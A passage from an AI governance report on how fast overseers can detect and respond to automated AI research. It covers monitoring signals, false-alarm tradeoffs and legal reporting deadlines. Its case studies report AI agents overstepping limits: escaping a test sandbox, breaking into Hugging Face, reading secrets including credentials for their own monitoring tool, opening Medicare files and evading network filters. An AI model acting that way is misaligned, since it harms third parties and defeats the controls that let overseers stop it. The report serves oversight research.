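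An overseer can still use the result to see that the assumed interval is out of date. If research runs at 1.9 times its earlier pace, work that used to take 12 months takes a little over six. But the result can't serve as an alarm for a process that takes 90 days.

### What outsiders could see

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has said it will admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access to systems, processes and data comparable to what its employees have. With that access, evaluators could read records of agent hours or computing power on the day the company creates them, and compare those records with what researchers say about their work.

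For its study, METR obtained data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. The work took 78 days, longer than the 60 allowed in the example, although permanent evaluators wouldn't have to start from nothing each time. Anthropic could also remove confidential information from the published report. METR acknowledged that the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than usual. An official overseer would need to see the full report, and would need evaluators to report a sudden change immediately rather than wait until they finished a study.

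Whistleblowers can be faster than any scheduled check, because an employee who sees something alarming can report it the same day. But they may not come forward, and automation leaves fewer people who could. Suppose that each person who knows about a hidden programme has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in any month, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a month is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If agents have replaced all but ten of them, the chance is about 18 per cent. An overseer should therefore rely less on whistleblowers as a company automates more.

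Monitors at data centres could collect readings continuously, but total computing power in use is a poor guide to its purpose. For example, on 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that the total changed by only about 2 per cent. A monitor that measured electricity use would probably have missed one of the largest shifts in the company's research that summer.

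To see such a shift, the monitor would have to know which model each job used and for what purpose. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could use one program to label the jobs on a computing cluster and another to classify the records of internal agents. With labelled jobs, an overseer could notice a change within days, but would be relying on the labels, so an independent party would have to check a sample of them against the actual work.

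Outsiders can track some signals of automation without a developer's permission. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had grown while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Anyone can repeat that analysis every week. The leading developers keep most of their code private, however, so public projects can show how habits are changing across the field but not when a particular company crosses a threshold.

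### Open and hidden automation

The detection lag has a known maximum if a developer reports honestly. If the developer hides its automation, the lag also includes the time until another source contradicts its reports, and nobody can put a firm limit on that time. Chan and colleagues note that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and recommend that independent groups check the results or collect the data themselves.

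AI companies' present openness is weak evidence of how they would behave under a binding rule. Anthropic told potential investors that its internal use of Claude was continuously speeding up its development and strengthening its leading position. A company seeking investment has reason to make its automation look impressive, but it would have reason to play it down, even without lying outright, if passing a threshold led to inspections or a pause. It could describe an agent's supervisor as giving "close direction", which would move a task from AL4 to AL3. Had the limit been 25 per cent, reclassifying one in twenty of the tasks Claude led in August would have brought Anthropic's figure below it.

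An overseer can make false reporting harder by asking for several figures that ought to agree. A developer that reported little automation would have to explain why its agents used a third of its research computing power, or why its engineers had stopped asking one another for help. At OpenAI, attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' regular help sessions for researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding its sessions. Few people would think to falsify attendance records. But a developer that ran its agents on a separate, undeclared cluster could keep all its declared figures consistent.

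Automation can also stay hidden without anyone intending it. OpenAI says its figures cover most but not all of its use of coding agents, because its researchers' tools change so quickly. If staff moved to a new tool that nobody was counting, reported automation could fall while actual automation rose. A reporting rule should therefore require developers to estimate the share of agent activity that their measurements miss.

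### Quick alarms and false alarms

An overseer can usually detect a change sooner by reacting to weaker evidence, but it will then investigate more developers that have done nothing unusual. This is why SAGSI included the false alarm probability among its four numbers.

Suppose that an overseer receives one figure a week from each of ten developers, such as the share of computing power that goes to internal agents. If nothing has changed at a developer, its figure still has a 5 per cent chance of being suspiciously high in any given week. After a real change, that chance rises to 60 per cent. The overseer must decide how many high readings it needs before it investigates. The table also includes a rule that uses two different signals, each with these error rates.

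| The overseer investigates after | False alarms a year | Average time to notice a real change | Chance of noticing within six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high reading | 26 | 1.7 weeks | Over 99 per cent |
| Two high readings in a row | About 1 | 4.4 weeks | 81 per cent |
| Three high readings in a row | 1 in 16 years | 9.1 weeks | 48 per cent |
| High readings on two signals in the same week | About 1 | 2.8 weeks | 93 per cent |

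Reacting to a single reading is fast but produces a false alarm every two weeks. If one of the ten developers changes its research each year, about 4 per cent of alarms will be genuine, and inspectors may come to treat them as a formality. Waiting for a second reading raises the genuine share to almost half but takes nearly three weeks longer. Waiting for a third almost eliminates false alarms, but the overseer would then miss the six-week mark more than half the time.

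Anthropic faces a similar choice when it monitors its agents for dangerous behaviour. Mint reports that one system checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines completed work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which further automated review reduces to about 50 that people look at. Staff could not read all the flagged transcripts themselves, but if the automated review wrongly discards a serious case, no human will see it. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

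In the table, combining two signals produces about as few false alarms as waiting for a second reading of the same signal, and it takes a week and a half less. This advantage depends on the signals being independent. Agent hours and computing power both tend to rise when a company gives its staff a new tool, so they could produce the same false alarm in the same week. If both figures come from the developer's own records, both could also be false. It would be better to pair a company's reported use of computing power with something the company doesn't control, such as an embedded evaluator's weekly check of a random sample of research tasks.

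## How quickly developers and governments can respond

The earlier examples assumed that an overseer needs 14 days to process a finding and 30 more to bring about a pause. Recent laws and codes set how long developers may take to report a problem. In three security incidents at OpenAI in 2026, AI agents got into places where they weren't supposed to be. These incidents are evidence of how fast an institution can notice a problem, decide what to do and act, but not of how fast research automation could become dangerous.

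### Reporting deadlines in three legal texts

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they meet their legal duties.

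The table draws on the copy of California's reporting rules in the legal database Counsel Stack, on the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI.

| Text | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock | Internal use of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | Covered, and the report must say whether internal use was involved |
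| RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | Covered, and the report must say whether internal use was involved |
| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Covered, because "use" includes the developer's own use |

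Unlike the IAEA's deadlines, every deadline in the table starts running only when the developer knows something. SB 53 counts its 15 days from the discovery of an incident, although a California State Assembly analysis of the bill described them as running from the incident itself. A developer that took 50 days to notice an incident could therefore report it on day 65 and still comply.

None of the texts bases its deadline on an estimated time to danger. The EU deadlines depend on the kind of harm, and the American 24-hour rules depend on whether lives are at immediate risk. The EU Code asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range and must explain their assumptions. But these are forecasts of when a capability will arrive, and the Code doesn't use them to set reporting deadlines.

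### Automation without an incident

A larger gap is that handing research over to AI does not count as a reportable incident. Under the RAISE Act, an incident must involve death, injury or the harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows the catastrophic risk has materially increased. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists nearly identical categories for California. A developer could go from automating a tenth of its research to automating nine tenths without having an incident to report, as long as none of these harms occurred and no model deceived it.

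The European Commission's Code lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the possible sources of systemic risk, so developers have to consider it when they assess their models. But its deadlines for incident reports apply only once a model has been involved in serious harm.

Both states also require large developers to send regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of SB 53, gives the interval as three months or another reasonable schedule, and New York's rule is similar. If a developer changed its research just after sending one summary, the next would arrive about 91 days later, which in the 90-day example is a day after dangerous acceleration begins. Even then, the summary might not mention the change, because the RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk by the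 scale of harm, not by the pace of research.

These rules set deadlines for companies but not for the state offices that must review each report. Neither the RAISE Act nor California's reporting section lets those offices halt a developer's research in response. The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

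The Commission may lack the staff to use its powers quickly. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter published an accompanying statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wanted the AI safety unit of the Commission's AI Office expanded to 100 staff. They also warned that employees constantly faced urgent deadlines, so nobody was responsible for following frontier AI development.

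### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym inside what was meant to be an isolated environment. They broke out and looked for material that would help them pass. OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
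|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Agents take control of a software server in OpenAI's research network. An alert leads staff to the test, but they advise that it need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The server fails. Staff discover the intrusion, rebuild the server and block the routes they know about. |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume, and agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems and copy private code. |
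| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it. |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert and begins to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident. |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model involved, then stops all training and use of it. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family. |

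Hugging Face's own count starts slightly earlier. The company recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026).

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents, and another five to stop all training and use of the main model. The stop came 28 days after the alert on 27 June. The first three weeks after the alert could count as detection lag or response time, depending on who counts as the overseer. The staff on call knew in June that agents were misusing the server. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the agents' communication with one another was. A rule for AI research would have to specify whose knowledge starts the response period. Otherwise, a company could say that its management hadn't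 yet been told.

The early July response was quick but didn't work. Staff took the compromised server offline on the day they found the intrusion and had a rebuilt one running that night. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July the agents were back on the internet, having found another way through the same software. Response time must therefore be measured until an action works, which may be much later than the first attempt.

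On 19 July the alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained full control of one of the underlying machines. The delay was long for staff trying to contain agents already loose in the network, though it is negligible for an overseer with 30 days available.

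OpenAI learned partly by luck that it was responsible for the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because an attacker had used them. The two companies had been in contact on 17 July, but only because OpenAI, as a customer, wanted to know whether its own data was safe. For several days, each company held part of the evidence needed to explain the attack.

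Most of this account comes from OpenAI, the company that made the mistakes. It asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the June decision to let the test continue and the response after 19 July. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings.

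OpenAI made its public disclosure one day after it found the link, sooner than any of the ordinary reporting deadlines would have required. The attack would probably have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, which allows five days for a report. Under the American definitions it might not have counted as an incident, since nobody died and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. A developer could thus meet its legal deadline and still report eight days after the agents had finished.

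### The Medicare files and the September pause

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had taken the broader step of pausing some training of its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement came 29 days after OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face, but the pause had already begun, so the delay before the pause was shorter.

The slowest of the three cases involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent opened Medicare files on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the files were opened. Depending on the day in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. More than half of the delay therefore came before the start of any deadline that runs from when the company learns of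 an incident. Even the shortest possible reporting delay was more than three times New York's 72-hour limit, and OpenAI would have met a 15-day limit only if it learned of the access on or after 26 August.

The response in the September case was much faster. An agent evaded network filtering on 20 September, and by 25 September OpenAI had announced a pause on most other work with its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked the pause to that agent, but the Associated Press linked it to incidents during the summer, when agents had probed American government websites. If the summer incidents were the cause, the response took weeks or months rather than at most five days.

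OpenAI may have become faster because it had spent the summer improving its procedures, but three incidents at one company can't establish that. OpenAI also chose to make these pauses, so they show how quickly a developer can stop when it wants to, which is probably faster than a government could make it stop.

### Testing the model before or after the pause

Suppose a law applied the existing reporting deadlines to a specified level of research automation. Suppose also that stopping the research took five days, the time OpenAI took to stop its main model after 20 July. An overseer might want to examine the developer's models before ordering a pause. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. The table shows how many days would remain for the developer to notice the change in automation.

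| Reporting deadline | 90 days to danger, pause first | 90 days to danger, evaluate first | 30 days to danger, pause first | 30 days to danger, evaluate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (New York) | 82 | 54 | 22 | None |
| 5 days (EU, cybersecurity) | 80 | 52 | 20 | None |
| 15 days (California) | 70 | 42 | 10 | None |

Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three shortens the response by 12 days, while postponing the evaluation until after the pause shortens it by 28. If dangerous acceleration could arrive in 30 days, an overseer that insisted on a full evaluation before a pause would always act too late.

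Five days is optimistic for a pause that a government has to impose, because OpenAI controlled its own machines and had already decided to stop. A developer that disputed the order might go to court or comply slowly. If stopping took 30 days, a New York-style deadline would leave 57 days in the 90-day case and none in the 30-day case. An overseer could regain much of that time by settling in advance what a developer must do after an alarm, so that disputes over the order happen before the emergency.

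### Actions agreed in advance

OpenAI has started to make such arrangements for itself. It is defining which kinds of behaviour its staff must escalate, how serious each is, and who can pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. It is also building tools to halt a type of test across the company. According to CyberScoop, staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem being detected, and work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. The agents reached the stored secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, so stopping the tests automatically an hour after that alert would probably have prevented this.

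OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after learning what the agents had done, and a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to recognise. An alert would not have been enough anyway, since the staff on call received one on 27 June, correctly traced it to the test, and let the test continue. An agreed rule that agents must stop when they attack the company's own servers would have removed that choice.

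The EU Code contains a weak version of this idea. Developers that follow it must describe in broad terms which safety measures they would need at each risk tier, and whether advice from governments would affect their decision to proceed. For research automation, a regulator could ask for something more specific. For example, weekly inspections might begin within two days of agents taking over half of a developer's experiments. At a higher level of automation, the developer might have to freeze the computing power available to its agents, and at the highest level it might have to stop them until an evaluation was complete.

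Someone must also be able to carry out these steps. The California State Assembly noted that an earlier draft of SB 53, unlike the previous bill SB 1047, didn't require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down a model. Shutting down a model completely can be difficult. OpenAI found another version of its model four days after it had stopped all training and use of the main one. A developer without an up-to-date list of its models and where they run could order a pause and mistakenly believe that everything had stopped.

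An automatic stop also has to be out of the agents' reach. On 19 July, agents read secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alarm that day. OpenAI's report recommends several independent controls because agents may attack the controls themselves.

### What a false alarm costs

The main objection to automatic pauses is that many alarms would be false, and each false alarm would stop useful research. In the earlier example with ten developers, an overseer that reacted to a single high reading had 26 false alarms a year, while one that waited for two high readings in a row had about one. The table shows how much of the developers' total research time would be lost if every false alarm stopped one developer completely.

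| Length of each pause | Reacting to one high reading | Waiting for two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.7 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| 7 days | 5 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 28 days | 20 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

Four-week pauses after every high reading would be hard to defend, because they would reduce research by a fifth. One-day pauses would reduce it only slightly under either rule. An overseer could therefore stop the work for a day after a single high reading, have someone review the evidence, and extend the pause only if the review or a second reading supported it. Existing reporting rules also separate a quick first report from a slower full one. Under the EU Code, a developer sends an initial report within days, updates it at least every four weeks, and has up to 60 days after resolving the incident to submit the final report.

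Whether a longer automatic pause is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a real alarm than to obey a false one. If the pause is the same length in both cases, it pays when

harm prevented per day by a justified pause > false alarms per real one × cost per day of a needless pause.

If one real change occurs each year among the ten developers, pausing after a single reading is worthwhile only if a day of unchecked acceleration does more than 26 times as much harm as a day of lost research. If a pause requires two readings, a day of acceleration only has to do slightly more harm than a day of lost research. People who expect an intelligence explosion would readily agree that both conditions are met, but those who expect modest growth spurts might think neither is. The disagreement about automatic pauses is therefore partly about how dangerous acceleration would be.

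The calculation treats every pause as a complete stop, but a narrow pause disrupts much less work. If the staff on call had halted the test on 27 June and the alert had proved harmless, OpenAI would have received some test results late. The September pause affected most work with the company's best models, so a mistake would have disrupted far more. Developers could also reduce the number of pauses by making their detectors less sensitive, an option the table omits. An overseer that allowed automatic pauses would therefore have to control the detectors' settings, or at least approve any change to them.

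### A channel between the United States and China

A pause in one country may do little if developers elsewhere continue, and governments have few quick ways to discuss a pause. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

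Such a channel could help in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where two organisations each had half of the evidence. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing might at first suspect the American government. A message could correct that within hours if officials on both sides were on duty and trusted it. The governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report and how soon. Otherwise each government would share only what it had already decided to disclose, and a case like the Medicare files could still take 84 days.

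It is harder to get governments to report research automation to a rival than to report a stray attack. The victim of an attack will probably notice it anyway, but a government that reports rapid automation at one of its companies reveals a lead that its rival may not have known about. The rival might respond by speeding up its own research. A government would have more reason to report if the rival had already promised to pause in return and to accept checks on the pause.

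The two governments would have to negotiate that promise beforehand. Cochran thought a month was too short for diplomacy over missing plutonium, even with a Board and a Security Council already in place. An AI overseer with 30 days for its whole response would have even less time for diplomacy, because stopping the research would also take part of the month.
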